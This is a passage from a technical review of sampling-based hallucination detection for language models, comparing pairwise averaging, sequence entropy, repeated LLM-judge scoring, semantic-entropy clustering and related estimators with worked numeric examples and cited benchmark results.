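Ten samples form 45 pairs, but the mean over those pairs is much less precise than a mean over 45 independent measurements, because each sample appears in nine pairs and one odd answer affects all nine. The amount of computation grows with the number of pairs. An entailment model that checks both directions needs 90 comparisons for ten samples and 380 for twenty, while comparing one main answer with twenty samples in a single direction needs only 20.

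The degree-matrix score also counts each sample's similarity to itself, which is normally 1. This multiplies U by 1 − 1/N on average, a 10% reduction with ten samples. The effect is harmless if every question has the same number of samples, but a threshold set with five samples will not suit scores computed from twenty.

### Averaging log-probabilities

If the model's token probabilities are available, a detector can measure how improbable each sample was. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a sum that grows as the answer becomes less likely. The average over samples,

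H = −(1/N) Σₙ log P(sₙ),

is called Monte Carlo sequence entropy, since it uses random samples to estimate the entropy of the model's distribution over complete answers. That entropy is low if the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high if it spreads the probability over many.

The score treats each wording as a separate answer. A model that always answers Canberra, but in five equally likely wordings, has an entropy of log 5, or about 1.61. A model that is equally likely to answer with the single word "Canberra" or "Sydney" has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. The first model therefore has the higher entropy, even though its answers all mean the same thing.

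Length has a large effect too. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer contributes 0.53 and a twenty-token answer contributes 2.11. Length normalisation divides each sample's log-probability by its number of tokens Lₙ:

H_norm = −(1/N) Σₙ (1/Lₙ) log P(sₙ).

Both answers now contribute 0.105. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which introduced the toolkit of the same name, tested both forms on two models with about seven billion parameters. It used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much answer quality improves when the most uncertain answers are removed. A ratio of 1 matches perfect rejection and 0 matches random rejection. The table also includes the probability of the main answer alone, which needs no sampling. All figures use ROUGE-L against a reference text to measure answer quality.

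| Model and task | Main answer's probability | Monte Carlo entropy | Length-normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, questions about a text | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Vicuna, German–English translation | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2, questions about a text | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2, German–English translation | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

Normalising helped with translation but hurt with questions, perhaps partly because of answer length. The reference answers to the questions average fewer than three tokens, so wordy answers score lower on ROUGE-L. Wordy answers also have higher plain entropy. Agnimo and colleagues cite earlier findings that response length can bias both the uncertainty score and the measure of correctness in this way. In these four tests, the plain average over samples was no better than the probability of the main answer, which takes far less compute.

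### Averaging repeated scores from a judge

A detector may have only a question and a finished answer, with no way of drawing more samples from the model that wrote it. Yang and colleagues designed their method for this case. A second language model, the judge, chooses criteria that suit the question, gives each a weight, scores the answer on each from 1 to 10 and combines the results:

s = Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ, where the weights wᵢ add up to 1.

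The detector runs the judge K times on the same answer and averages the overall scores. High scores here mean that the answer looks true. In one example, the judge scores the answer "Norway" to the question of which country hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics. It weights factual grounding at 60%, and temporal consistency and semantic precision at 20% each. Its output identifies St. Moritz, Switzerland, as the site of the games and gives the lowest possible overall score, 1.

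This mean has a different purpose from the other three. It is meant to remove disagreement among several judgments of one answer, which is mostly noise, whereas a detector that samples several answers uses their disagreement as evidence of hallucination. Ten judgments that all equal 2 indicate a bad answer, even though they agree perfectly.

Yang and colleagues trained the judge, a version of Qwen2.5 7B, to reproduce scores based on each answer's similarity to a reference answer. They then measured how the AUROC changed with the number of runs.

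| Dataset | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| SciQ | 0.851 | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.861 |
| NQ Open | 0.869 | 0.893 | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| CoQA | 0.886 | 0.894 | 0.901 | 0.899 |

Averaging five runs raised the AUROC by 0.010 to 0.035 over a single run, while ten runs took twice as long as five and added almost nothing. Training the judge helped much more, raising the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.665 to 0.863. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the training and test labels came from the same kind of similarity score. With labels from DeepSeek-V3 instead, the AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.804, still higher than SelfCheckGPT's 0.714.

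Yang and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee, based on Hoeffding's inequality, for how close the average of K scores is to the judge's long-run average:

P(error ≥ u) ≤ 2 exp(−2Ku² / 81).

The 81 is the square of the distance from 1 to 10. For five runs and an error of one point, the right-hand side is about 1.77, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Bringing it below 5% would take about 150 runs. But the inequality allows for the most erratic judge possible, and the table suggests that this one is much steadier. A more basic limit is that the guarantee concerns the distance to the judge's own long-run average, which may itself be wrong.

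### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Suppose each score is the sum of a true value t, a bias b that is the same every time, and random noise eₙ with standard deviation σ:

xₙ = t + b + eₙ.

If the noise terms are independent, the variance of the mean is σ²/N, so the noise variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The bias does not shrink at all. The expected squared error is

b² + σ²/N.

With b = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the typical error (the square root of this quantity) is 0.22 for one score, 0.11 for twenty and 0.10 for a hundred. After twenty scores, nearly all the remaining error is bias.

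A bias that is the same for every answer matters little, because it leaves the ranking unchanged and whoever runs the detector can adjust the threshold. Bias does harm when it varies from answer to answer, for example if the judge always rates confident-sounding answers as more reliable. Entailment models can also have such a bias. If ten samples have identical wording, a fixed classifier makes the same mistake on all ten, so the mistake remains in the average.

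In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores varied more between language-model judges than between runs of the same judge. The standard deviation over ten runs of the same judge was about 0.04 to 0.05, depending on the metric, compared with 0.10 to 0.22 between three different judges. For faithfulness to a supplied text, Mistral Large 3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini 0.823. Rerunning either model would make its average more precise but would not close this gap of 0.075. SelfCheckGPT's verdicts show a similar pattern. GPT-3 and ChatGPT agreed on about 82% of 7,632 comparisons, but about three-quarters of their disagreements went in the same direction, which is hard to explain by chance.

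Errors that repeat across runs are correlated, and the benefit of averaging then falls quickly. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, N scores are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated ρ for juries made up of a single judge model, on a test of whether judges prefer the better of two responses. It was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. By this formula, ten votes from a Qwen3 judge are worth about 1.05 independent votes at most, and ten from a MiniMax judge about 1.4. The same problem affects means and majority votes.

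Using different judges can help because their biases differ. *CyclicJudge* (2026) divides the variation in benchmark scores into random noise and a fixed offset for each judge, and concludes that reducing the offsets requires several judges. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), groups of three different models had 37.0% less bias than single judges when rating sentiment and 34.6% less when rating toxicity. The rest remained, presumably in part because the models share some biases. *CyclicJudge* measures each offset against its panel's average, so it cannot detect an error that the whole panel makes.

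*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human-labelled answers to estimate how often a judge errs and to correct its overall results. The correction improves the estimate of how many answers are right but does not identify which individual judgments were wrong. For a detector, human labels are mainly useful for setting the threshold and choosing between comparison methods.

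Sampled answers can also share a bias. Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article and kept the prompt-based comparison. The passage-level correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.86. More samples would probably not have closed that gap, because the gains had already flattened out by 20 samples.

### A mean or a vote on verdicts

A detector with graded scores can average them, or it can turn each score into a verdict and count the verdicts. Suppose ten samples give a sentence six contradiction scores of 0.45 and four of 0.95. The mean is

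(6 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.95) / 10 = 0.65.

If a score above 0.5 counts as "hallucinated", only four of the ten verdicts are "hallucinated". With 0.5 as the threshold for the mean too, averaging flags the sentence but a majority vote does not. The opposite can also happen. Six scores of 0.55 and four of 0.05 average 0.35, so only the majority vote flags the sentence.

Whether the mean or the vote is more trustworthy depends on what a score of 0.45 means. If the scores are well calibrated, the expected number of contradicting samples is 6.5 out of ten, and the mean is the better estimate because the vote discards six scores just below the threshold. But an entailment model might give 0.45 to any harmless change of topic or phrasing. In that case the six middling scores carry no information, and the vote's count of four clear contradictions is the better summary. SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant may have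 this problem because its formula ignores the neutral class.

Rounding also wastes information when the scores are good. If the noise follows a bell curve centred near the threshold, a vote needs about 57% more samples than a mean to be equally precise. In a small practical comparison, SelfCheckGPT's question-answering variant reached a passage-level correlation of 0.57 when it simply counted mismatched answers, and 0.61 when it gave less weight to questions that the text could not answer well. Its results for single sentences barely changed.

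Voting is safer than averaging when a few scores can be extremely large. If scores lie between 0 and 1, changing one of ten moves the mean by at most 0.1, but negative log-probabilities have no upper limit. If nine samples have a negative log-probability of 2 and one rambling sample has 60, the mean is 7.8, nearly four times the typical value. Counting how many samples exceed a threshold, or taking the median, keeps that one sample from deciding the result.

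## Clustering: grouping answers by meaning before measuring disagreement

Semantic entropy, the usual measure for clustered answers, takes every group of matching answers into account. A majority vote uses only the size of the largest group, and an average over pairs doesn't form groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues revised the method a year later.

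### How semantic entropy works

The procedure for one question is as follows:

1. Draw the samples. Ten is the usual number.
2. Put the first sample in a cluster of its own.
3. Take the next sample and compare it with the first member of each existing cluster. The entailment model runs in both directions, and its input includes the question.
4. If each answer implies the other, add the sample to that cluster. If no cluster matches, start a new one.
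5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every sample has a cluster.
6. Give each cluster C a probability p(C).
7. Calculate the entropy over the clusters:

SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C), summed over all the clusters.

The entropy is 0 if all the samples fall into one cluster. With k clusters, its maximum is ln k, which occurs when the clusters are equally likely.

The ten samples about the capital of Australia form a Canberra cluster of seven and a Sydney cluster of three, so

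SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61.

This is close to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for two clusters. If each wording counted as a separate answer, the same samples would have an entropy of 1.50. These values are in nats, the unit for entropy computed with the natural logarithm. Some papers, including *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026), use base 2, which gives 0.88 bits for this example. The base doesn't affect the ranking of questions, but a threshold in nats is wrong for scores in bits.

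### Cluster probabilities from likelihoods or from counts

If the model's token probabilities are available, a cluster's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its answers. Suppose the model gives the four Canberra wordings probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.07, and gives "Sydney" 0.25. The two clusters then have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25. The remaining 0.15 belongs to answers that don't appear in the samples, so the detector divides both probabilities by 0.85 so that they add up to 1. This gives 0.71 and 0.29, and the entropy is again 0.61.

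This division is also necessary because Farquhar and colleagues normalise each answer's log-probability by its length, which can leave several wordings of the same answer with values near 0.8 each. Without the division, these values would add up to far more than 1, which is impossible for a probability.

Kuhn and colleagues used a different formula to estimate the entropy from samples, averaging −ln p(C) over the clusters with equal weight. Taken literally, it gives a 0.9/0.1 split a score of 1.20 and an even split only 0.69, although the even split shows far more disagreement. The later formula weights each cluster by its probability and correctly scores the even split higher, at 0.69 compared with 0.33.

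The simpler option is to use the share of samples in each cluster, as in the calculation with 0.7 and 0.3. Farquhar and colleagues call this discrete semantic entropy. They needed it for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time, and on other models it performed about as well as the likelihood version.

### Counting the clusters

An even simpler score is the number of clusters. Kuhn and colleagues tried it on ten answers per question from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and from CoQA, which also supplies a passage with each question.

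| Dataset | Average clusters when the main answer was right | Average clusters when it was wrong | AUROC, number of clusters | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 1.27 | 1.77 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 1.89 | 3.89 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The number of clusters worked fairly well on TriviaQA, where wrong answers came with about two more clusters than correct ones. It worked much less well on CoQA, perhaps because most questions produced only one or two clusters. Ten answers split nine to one and ten split five to five both form 2 clusters, but their entropies are 0.33 and 0.69.

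Whole numbers also hide partial agreement. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about the city whose patron god was Zeus. "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor completely different ones. Their continuous version of the count uses the table of pairwise similarities W from which they also calculate the degree-matrix score. It treats the samples as points in a network, with links as strong as the similarities. Let D be the diagonal matrix that contains the row sums of W, and let I be the identity matrix. The normalised graph Laplacian and the score are

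L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)  and  U = Σₖ max(0, 1 − λₖ),

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of L. A standard theorem explains why this measures the number of meanings. If the network falls into separate groups with no links between them, L has one eigenvalue of 0 for each group, and each of these adds 1 to the score. When all similarities are 0 or 1 and the groups are clear, the remaining eigenvalues are 1 and add nothing.

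With only two answers and a similarity of w between them, the formula reduces to

U = 2 / (1 + w).

U is 2 for two unrelated answers, 1 for two equivalent answers, and 1.33 for two answers with a similarity of 0.5. For the seven Canberra and three Sydney samples, U is 2 if every Canberra–Sydney pair has a similarity of 0, and 1.60 if the entailment model gives every such pair a similarity of 0.2. The score therefore doesn't need a yes-or-no decision about each pair, but it depends on how meaningful the model's probabilities are.

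### How clustering goes wrong

The clustering procedure compares each new sample with just one member of each cluster, which assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive (if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C). But an entailment model sometimes accepts answers that are only nearly equivalent, so this assumption can fail. Suppose the model accepts "about 1,050 km" as equivalent to both "about 1,000 km" and "about 1,100 km", but doesn't accept those two as equivalent to each other. If "about 1,050 km" comes first, both of the others join its cluster, and the entropy is 0. If "about 1,000 km" comes first, "about 1,100 km" ends up alone, and the entropy is 0.64. The order of the samples is random, so the warning score is partly random too. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this problem but report that the groupings usually looked clear-cut when they inspected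 them.

Requiring entailment in both directions can split answers that a reader would group together. Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025), in *SINdex*, illustrate this with six answers to the question of which planet is third from the sun:

- "It is Earth"
- "The answer is Earth"
- "I think it could be Earth"
- "The answer is Saturn"
- "It is not Earth, it's Saturn"
- "Mars"

There are three planets, so ideally there would be three clusters, but clustering by entailment produced five. "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" implies "The answer is Saturn", but the entailment model did not accept the reverse because the shorter answer doesn't mention Earth. The entropy is 1.01 with clusters of three, two and one, and 1.56 with one pair and four single answers. This is partly a failure of the model rather than the rule, because only one planet can be third from the sun, so "The answer is Saturn"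 does rule out Earth in the context of the question.

The strict rule sometimes separates answers whose differences don't matter. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998, so the clustering separated them and the detector wrongly flagged the answer.

For short answers about biographical facts, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser test, which counts two answers as equivalent if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. This would put the full date and the year together, because the date implies the year. But it makes failures of transitivity more likely. Suppose the samples are "in the 1990s", "1994" and "1998", in that order. Both years imply the decade, so both join its cluster and the entropy is 0, even though the two years contradict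 each other.

The cut-off for entailment also affects which answers are grouped together. Kuhn and colleagues merge two answers only if entailment is the model's most probable label in both directions. Lin and colleagues merge them if entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.3 to entailment, 0.5 to neutral and 0.2 to contradiction in each direction, the first rule keeps the answers separate and the second merges them.

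Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labelled examples from each dataset and found it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA. Even a 5% error rate could split many clusters, because ten equivalent samples need nine correct comparisons to stay together. If errors were independent, all nine would be correct only about 63% of the time. The real rate of false splits must be lower than this implies, since correctly answered CoQA questions averaged only 1.27 clusters. Many samples probably had identical wording, which makes them easy to compare.

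At a temperature of 1.5, the model's accuracy fell to 61% in a check of 100 examples from CoQA. Many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, so there was often no clear meaning to compare. At this temperature, length-normalised entropy, which does no clustering, performed better than semantic entropy. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at a temperature of 0.5, which left enough variety without making the answers much worse. Farquhar and colleagues sampled newer models at a temperature of 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such settings.

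False splits raise the entropy and false merges lower it. If clustering separates one of ten equivalent answers from the other nine, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33, which may cause a false alarm. If it merges the Canberra and Sydney samples, the entropy falls from 0.61 to 0, and the detector misses the disagreement. Whoever runs the detector therefore has to decide which mistake is worse before choosing a stricter or looser test.

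### Clustering with embeddings

Abdaljalil and colleagues compare the answers' embeddings instead of testing for entailment. They attach the question to each answer, calculate the embeddings and then use agglomerative clustering:

1. Start with every answer in its own cluster.
2. Find the two clusters whose members have the highest average cosine similarity.
3. Merge them if that average is at least 0.95.
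4. Repeat until no two clusters are similar enough.

Because each merge depends on all the members of both clusters, the order of the samples matters only when there are ties. For the planet question, this method found the three clusters for Earth, Saturn and Mars.

The cut-off of 0.95 came from trying several values between 0.70 and 0.95. Lower values worked less well, and values above 0.95 were too strict. The best cut-off is probably so high because every text contains the same question, which makes even conflicting answers look similar. Another embedding model, or much longer answers, might need a different cut-off.

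Abdaljalil and colleagues also change the entropy formula. They multiply each cluster's share pᵢ by the average similarity cᵢ of the answers inside it:

SINdex = −Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ ln(pᵢcᵢ).

If the Canberra cluster has an average similarity of 0.97 and the Sydney cluster 0.96, the score is 0.62 instead of 0.61. The adjustment is meant to raise the score when a cluster is loose, because its answers may contain some hidden disagreement. But it can also lower the entropy, contrary to what Abdaljalil and colleagues claim, because it reduces the contribution of any cluster whose share is below 1/e, or about 37%. For example, five clusters of two samples each have an entropy of 1.61, which falls to 1.58 if every cluster has an average similarity of 0.95. The adjustment is small because only very similar answers get into the same cluster.

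The reported gains over semantic entropy, up to 9.3% in AUROC, warrant some caution. Abdaljalil and colleagues counted a main answer as right only if the similarity between its embedding and the reference answer's embedding was above 0.95. The detector and the labels therefore rely on the same kind of comparison and may share the same mistakes.

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, do not use a fixed similarity cut-off. They choose the number of clusters K separately for each question, using a method called K-medoids. It picks K of the actual answers as representatives, or medoids, and assigns every other answer to the nearest one. A person can then read the medoids to see which meanings the method found. The choice of K has three parts:

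1. Try each K from 2 upwards, and reject any grouping in which the average distance from a cluster's members to their medoid exceeds a limit τ.
2. Score the remaining groupings with the Davies–Bouldin index, which is low when clusters are compact and far apart.
3. Stop adding clusters when the index no longer improves much, according to a second limit γ. If there is no clear stopping point, take the K with the lowest index.

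The index compares each cluster with the neighbour that it is hardest to separate from:

DB = (1/K) Σᵢ maxⱼ≠ᵢ (Sᵢ + Sⱼ) / Mᵢⱼ,

where Sᵢ is the spread of cluster i and Mᵢⱼ is the distance between clusters i and j. Once K is settled, the detector adds up the likelihoods in each cluster and calculates the entropy as usual.

The index needs at least two clusters, so the method handles complete agreement separately. It uses a single cluster only if all the embeddings are practically identical. As described, it would therefore split ten different phrasings of "Canberra" into at least two clusters. Before computing the embeddings, it removes articles and converts the answers to lowercase, which helps with trivial differences but not with the difference between "Canberra" and "It is Canberra".

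Raveendran and colleagues tested the method on four models with about seven billion parameters and five question sets. It had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations, but many of the margins were small. With Falcon-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, for example, it reached 0.796 and ordinary semantic entropy 0.791, each with an uncertainty of about 0.02. The new method also had an advantage because Raveendran and colleagues used labelled answers to choose τ and γ for each combination, whereas ordinary semantic entropy needs labels only to set the final threshold. The average τ ranged from 0.11 for Falcon to 0.23 for Llama 2 7B Chat, so a value that suits one model may not suit another. The results suggest that embeddings can replace an entailment model for short answers, but not that they are clearly better.

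### Why a few samples underestimate the entropy

Even perfect clustering can't find a meaning that no sample contains. Five samples form at most five clusters, so the entropy calculated from cluster counts can't exceed ln 5 ≈ 1.61. If the model's answers have twenty equally likely meanings, the true entropy is ln 20 ≈ 3.00. The average estimate is even lower than 1.61 because samples sometimes share a meaning by chance.

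| Samples from twenty equally likely meanings | Highest possible estimate | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 2.90 |

The error is much smaller when there are few meanings. For two equally likely answers, ten samples give an average entropy of about 0.64 instead of 0.69. The bias therefore compresses the upper end of the scale. A question with ten possible meanings and one with fifty may both produce ten different samples and get the same score.

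Using few samples may affect the ranking of questions less than the estimate itself. Kuhn and colleagues tested up to 20 samples per question on CoQA and found no significant improvement in detection beyond ten.

### Estimating the meanings that no sample contains

A small sample of answers can miss rare meanings, just as a short ecological survey can miss rare species. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) applies ecologists' solution to semantic clusters to estimate the semantic alphabet size, which is the total number of different meanings the model could give in answer to a question.

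The estimate starts from the clusters that contain only one sample. If there are many of these, more sampling would probably turn up further meanings. Let n be the number of samples, k the number of clusters and f₁ the number of clusters with a single sample. The Good–Turing method estimates the coverage and, from it, the total number of meanings:

coverage = 1 − f₁/n  and  total = k / coverage.

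If ten samples form clusters of 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, then f₁ is 3, the coverage is 0.7, and the estimated total is 6 / 0.7 ≈ 8.6 meanings, six of which appear in the samples. For the Canberra and Sydney clusters, f₁ is 0, so the estimate stays at two.

The Chao–Shen formula uses the coverage to correct the entropy. It multiplies each cluster's share by the coverage, which sets aside some probability for unseen meanings. If qᵢ is the reduced share, the corrected entropy is

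H = −Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ / (1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ).

The denominator is the chance that a meaning with probability qᵢ appears at least once in n samples. Rare meanings have a small denominator, so those that do appear get more weight, which compensates for those that don't. The correction raises the entropy from 1.70 to 2.15 in the example with six clusters, but only from 0.61 to 0.62 in the Canberra example.

The Good–Turing estimate fails when every sample has a different meaning, because the coverage is 0. McCabe and colleagues use the eigenvalue score in that case and the larger of the two estimates otherwise. They also put this hybrid number into the entropy formula.

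McCabe and colleagues tested the corrections on five open models with between 3.8 and 12 billion parameters. They used three existing question sets and their own, POTATO, which has 131 questions with up to 722 acceptable kinds of answer. A model's true semantic entropy is unknown, so they used the likelihood version with 100 samples as a stand-in. Each cell in the table gives the lowest and highest mean squared error among the five models for an estimate from ten samples.

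| Question set | Entropy from plain counts | Chao–Shen correction | Hybrid correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.09–0.68 | 0.08–0.56 | 0.06–0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18–1.43 | 0.15–0.91 | 0.12–0.75 |
| POTATO | 0.35–1.91 | 0.29–1.58 | 0.24–0.73 |
| BioASQ | 1.64–2.04 | 0.96–1.31 | 0.69–0.83 |

The hybrid correction had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. But with a squared error of 0.8, a typical estimate is still off by about 0.9 nats, more than the difference between complete agreement and an even split between two answers. The stand-in is probably a little too low as well, since 100 samples can miss rare meanings.

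Clustering mistakes make the Chao–Shen correction less reliable. Suppose ten samples all mean the same thing, but the entailment model puts one of them in its own cluster. The true entropy is 0, but plain counts give 0.33. The correction raises this to 0.53 because it counts the stray answer as a sign of unseen meanings. McCabe and colleagues did not compare clustering methods, but they note that false splits raise the entropy estimate while small samples lower it.

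For detecting wrong answers, the hybrid correction ranked highest among the entropy estimates, but two estimates of the number of meanings did better. With 95% confidence, the eigenvalue score ranked between first and third, and the hybrid number between first and fourth. The other top method was kernel language entropy, which uses graded similarities without forming clusters. In Kuhn and colleagues' tests, a plain count of meanings did worse than semantic entropy. The eigenvalue score and the hybrid number may do better than the plain count because they can take fractional values, and so can separate questions that have the same number of clusters.

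### What the comparisons cost

Clustering by entailment can need as many comparisons as averaging over all pairs. For ten samples, that is 45 two-way checks, or 90 runs of the entailment model. Clustering needs this many only if all the samples have different meanings. If they all mean the same, each new sample matches the first cluster, so nine checks are enough. The Canberra and Sydney samples need 11 checks if a Canberra answer comes first and 15 if a Sydney answer does, as long as the program stops at the first match.

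| Method | Model runs for 10 samples | Model runs for 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with one main answer, one direction | 10 | 20 |
| Clustering by entailment | 18–90 | 38–380 |
| Eigenvalue score | 90 | 380 |
| Clustering by embeddings | 10 | 20 |

The eigenvalue score always requires comparing every pair of answers because it uses the whole table of similarities. Embedding methods also compare every pair, but they only calculate distances between lists of numbers, which takes very little time.

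The compute needed for each run depends on the model that compares the answers. Kuhn and colleagues point out that their entailment model compares two answers in less time than the main model takes to write one token, so even 90 runs add little to the time needed to generate ten answers. With GPT-3.5, which Farquhar and colleagues chose for sentence-length answers, every run is a separate request to a much larger model. Abdaljalil and colleagues report that their method is 60 times faster than clustering by entailment at 200 samples per question, with up to 19,900 pairs to check. However, their method's AUROC levelled off after about ten samples, so few detectors would need 200.

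## Where the three rules give different verdicts

Voting, averaging and semantic entropy can all work from the same clusters, so we can compare their formulas directly. If we assume for now that the equivalence test never makes a mistake, the samples for a question fall into clusters with shares p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, which add up to 1. Each rule applies a different formula to those shares.

### One family of formulas

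Voting uses only the largest share, so its warning score is 1 − max pₖ.

Averaging over pairs uses the squares of the shares. If cluster k contains nₖ of the n samples, then nₖ² of the n² ordered pairs lie inside it, counting each sample's pair with itself. A pair scores 1 if the two samples agree and 0 if they don't, so the mean agreement is

(1/n²) Σ nₖ² = Σ pₖ²,

and the warning score is 1 − Σ pₖ², as in the degree-matrix score with similarities of 0 or 1.

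Semantic entropy is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

The three rules summarise the same numbers in different ways. Each sample has one number, which is the fraction of all the samples, including itself, that share its meaning. With seven Canberra samples and three Sydney samples, this fraction is 0.7 for each Canberra sample and 0.3 for each Sydney sample.

| Rule | Summary of the ten fractions | Value | Rényi order |
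|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Largest value | 0.70 | ∞ |
| Mean pairwise agreement | Arithmetic mean | 0.58 | 2 |
| Semantic entropy | Geometric mean | 0.54 | 1 |
| Number of clusters | Harmonic mean | 0.50 | 0 |

Semantic entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the geometric mean, and the number of clusters is 1 divided by the harmonic mean.

The last column refers to a family of entropies that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi defined. The entropy of order α is

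H_α = ln(Σ pₖ^α) / (1 − α).

At order 0, every term in the sum is 1, so H₀ is the logarithm of the number of clusters. At order 1, the formula becomes 0/0, but its limit is the Shannon entropy. H₂ is −ln Σ pₖ². As α grows, the largest share dominates the sum, and H_α approaches −ln max pₖ. Taking a logarithm doesn't change the ranking of the questions, so each rule has the same AUROC as the corresponding Rényi entropy.

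The order α determines how much small clusters matter. Counting clusters gives a cluster of one sample the same weight as a cluster of nine, while voting considers only the largest cluster. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) applies the Rényi family to a model's distribution over complete texts, where different wordings count separately. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) measures how widely a model's answers spread in meaning. It uses order 2 because order 2 has an exact formula for the kind of distribution the method predicts, while Shannon entropy generally does not.

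### With two possible answers, the rules agree

Suppose that no question has more than two different answers, and let m be the larger share, which lies between 0.5 and 1. The warning scores for voting, pairwise averaging and entropy are

1 − m,  2m(1 − m)  and  −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m).

The derivatives of the three scores with respect to m are −1, 2 − 4m and ln((1 − m)/m), which are all negative when m is above 0.5, so all three scores fall as m rises. They therefore rank yes-or-no questions identically and have the same AUROC on any dataset of such questions, provided that every sample is a clear yes or no. The number of clusters can rank the questions differently because it does not depend on how many samples are in each cluster.

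The scores are still on different scales. When one of ten matching samples changes to another answer, the voting score rises from 0 to 0.1, a fifth of its value for an even split. Entropy rises from 0 to 0.33, nearly half of its value for an even split. Each rule therefore needs its own threshold. If a detector judges longer answers by averaging the scores of their claims, the choice of rule can also change how those answers rank.

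### Six to four against seven and three strays

With three or more possible answers, the rules can contradict one another. Suppose ten samples for the capital of Australia give Canberra six times and Sydney four times. Ten samples for the capital of New Zealand give Wellington seven times, and Auckland, Christchurch and Hamilton once each.

| Warning score | Australia, 6–4 | New Zealand, 7–1–1–1 | Question with the lower warning |
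|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 0.40 | 0.30 | New Zealand |
| Pairwise averaging | 0.48 | 0.48 | Neither |
| Semantic entropy | 0.67 | 0.94 | Australia |
| Number of clusters | 2 | 4 | Australia |

The mean agreement is 0.52 for both questions (0.36 + 0.16 and 0.49 + 0.03). Leaving out self-pairs doesn't break the tie, since 21 of the 45 pairs agree in each case. Entropy is higher for New Zealand because each of the three stray answers adds 0.23, while the four Sydney samples together add only 0.37.

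Running totals of the samples, added from each question's largest cluster to its smallest, can show that such a conflict is impossible. If one question's total is never below the other's, every rule in the Rényi family gives that question an equal or lower warning. For example, an 8–1–1 split has running totals of 8, 9 and 10, and a 6–3–1 split has 6, 9 and 10, so no rule in the family gives 8–1–1 the higher warning. The check does not rule out a conflict between 7–1–1–1 and 6–4, because 7–1–1–1 has the higher total after one cluster (7 against 6) but the lower total after two (8 against 10).

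With five samples or fewer, the three rules never rank two splits in opposite orders, though voting gives the same score to some splits that the other two separate, such as 3–2 and 3–1–1. Opposite rankings first occur with six samples, where voting ranks 4–1–1 above 3–3 and entropy does the reverse. Ten samples can split in 42 ways, which gives 861 pairs of different splits. Voting and entropy rank 64 of these pairs in opposite orders. Voting ties on another 109, and entropy separates all of them. Some splits are much more common than others, so these counts don't show how often the rules would conflict in practice.

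### If the shares are calibrated, voting ranks best

Suppose the shares are calibrated in a strong sense, so that whenever a question has shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the answer in cluster k is right with probability pₖ. If the user sees the winning answer, the probability that it is right equals the largest share.

Now take two questions whose winning answers have shares a and b, with a larger than b. The pair affects the AUROC only if one answer is right and the other is wrong. If the two outcomes are independent, only the answer with share a is right with probability a(1 − b), and only the answer with share b is right with probability b(1 − a). The first probability is larger by a − b, so it is best to rank the answer with the larger share as safer in every pair, and no other formula based on the shares can do better on average.

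Suppose each winning answer is correct with probability equal to its share of the votes, independently of the other. For a 7–1–1–1 split and a 6–4 split, the probability that only the 6–4 winner is wrong is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the probability that only the 7–1–1–1 winner is wrong is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. When exactly one winner is wrong, it is therefore the 6–4 winner 61% of the time. On a large set of questions with equal numbers of these two splits, voting would have an AUROC of 0.55, pairwise averaging 0.50 and entropy 0.45.

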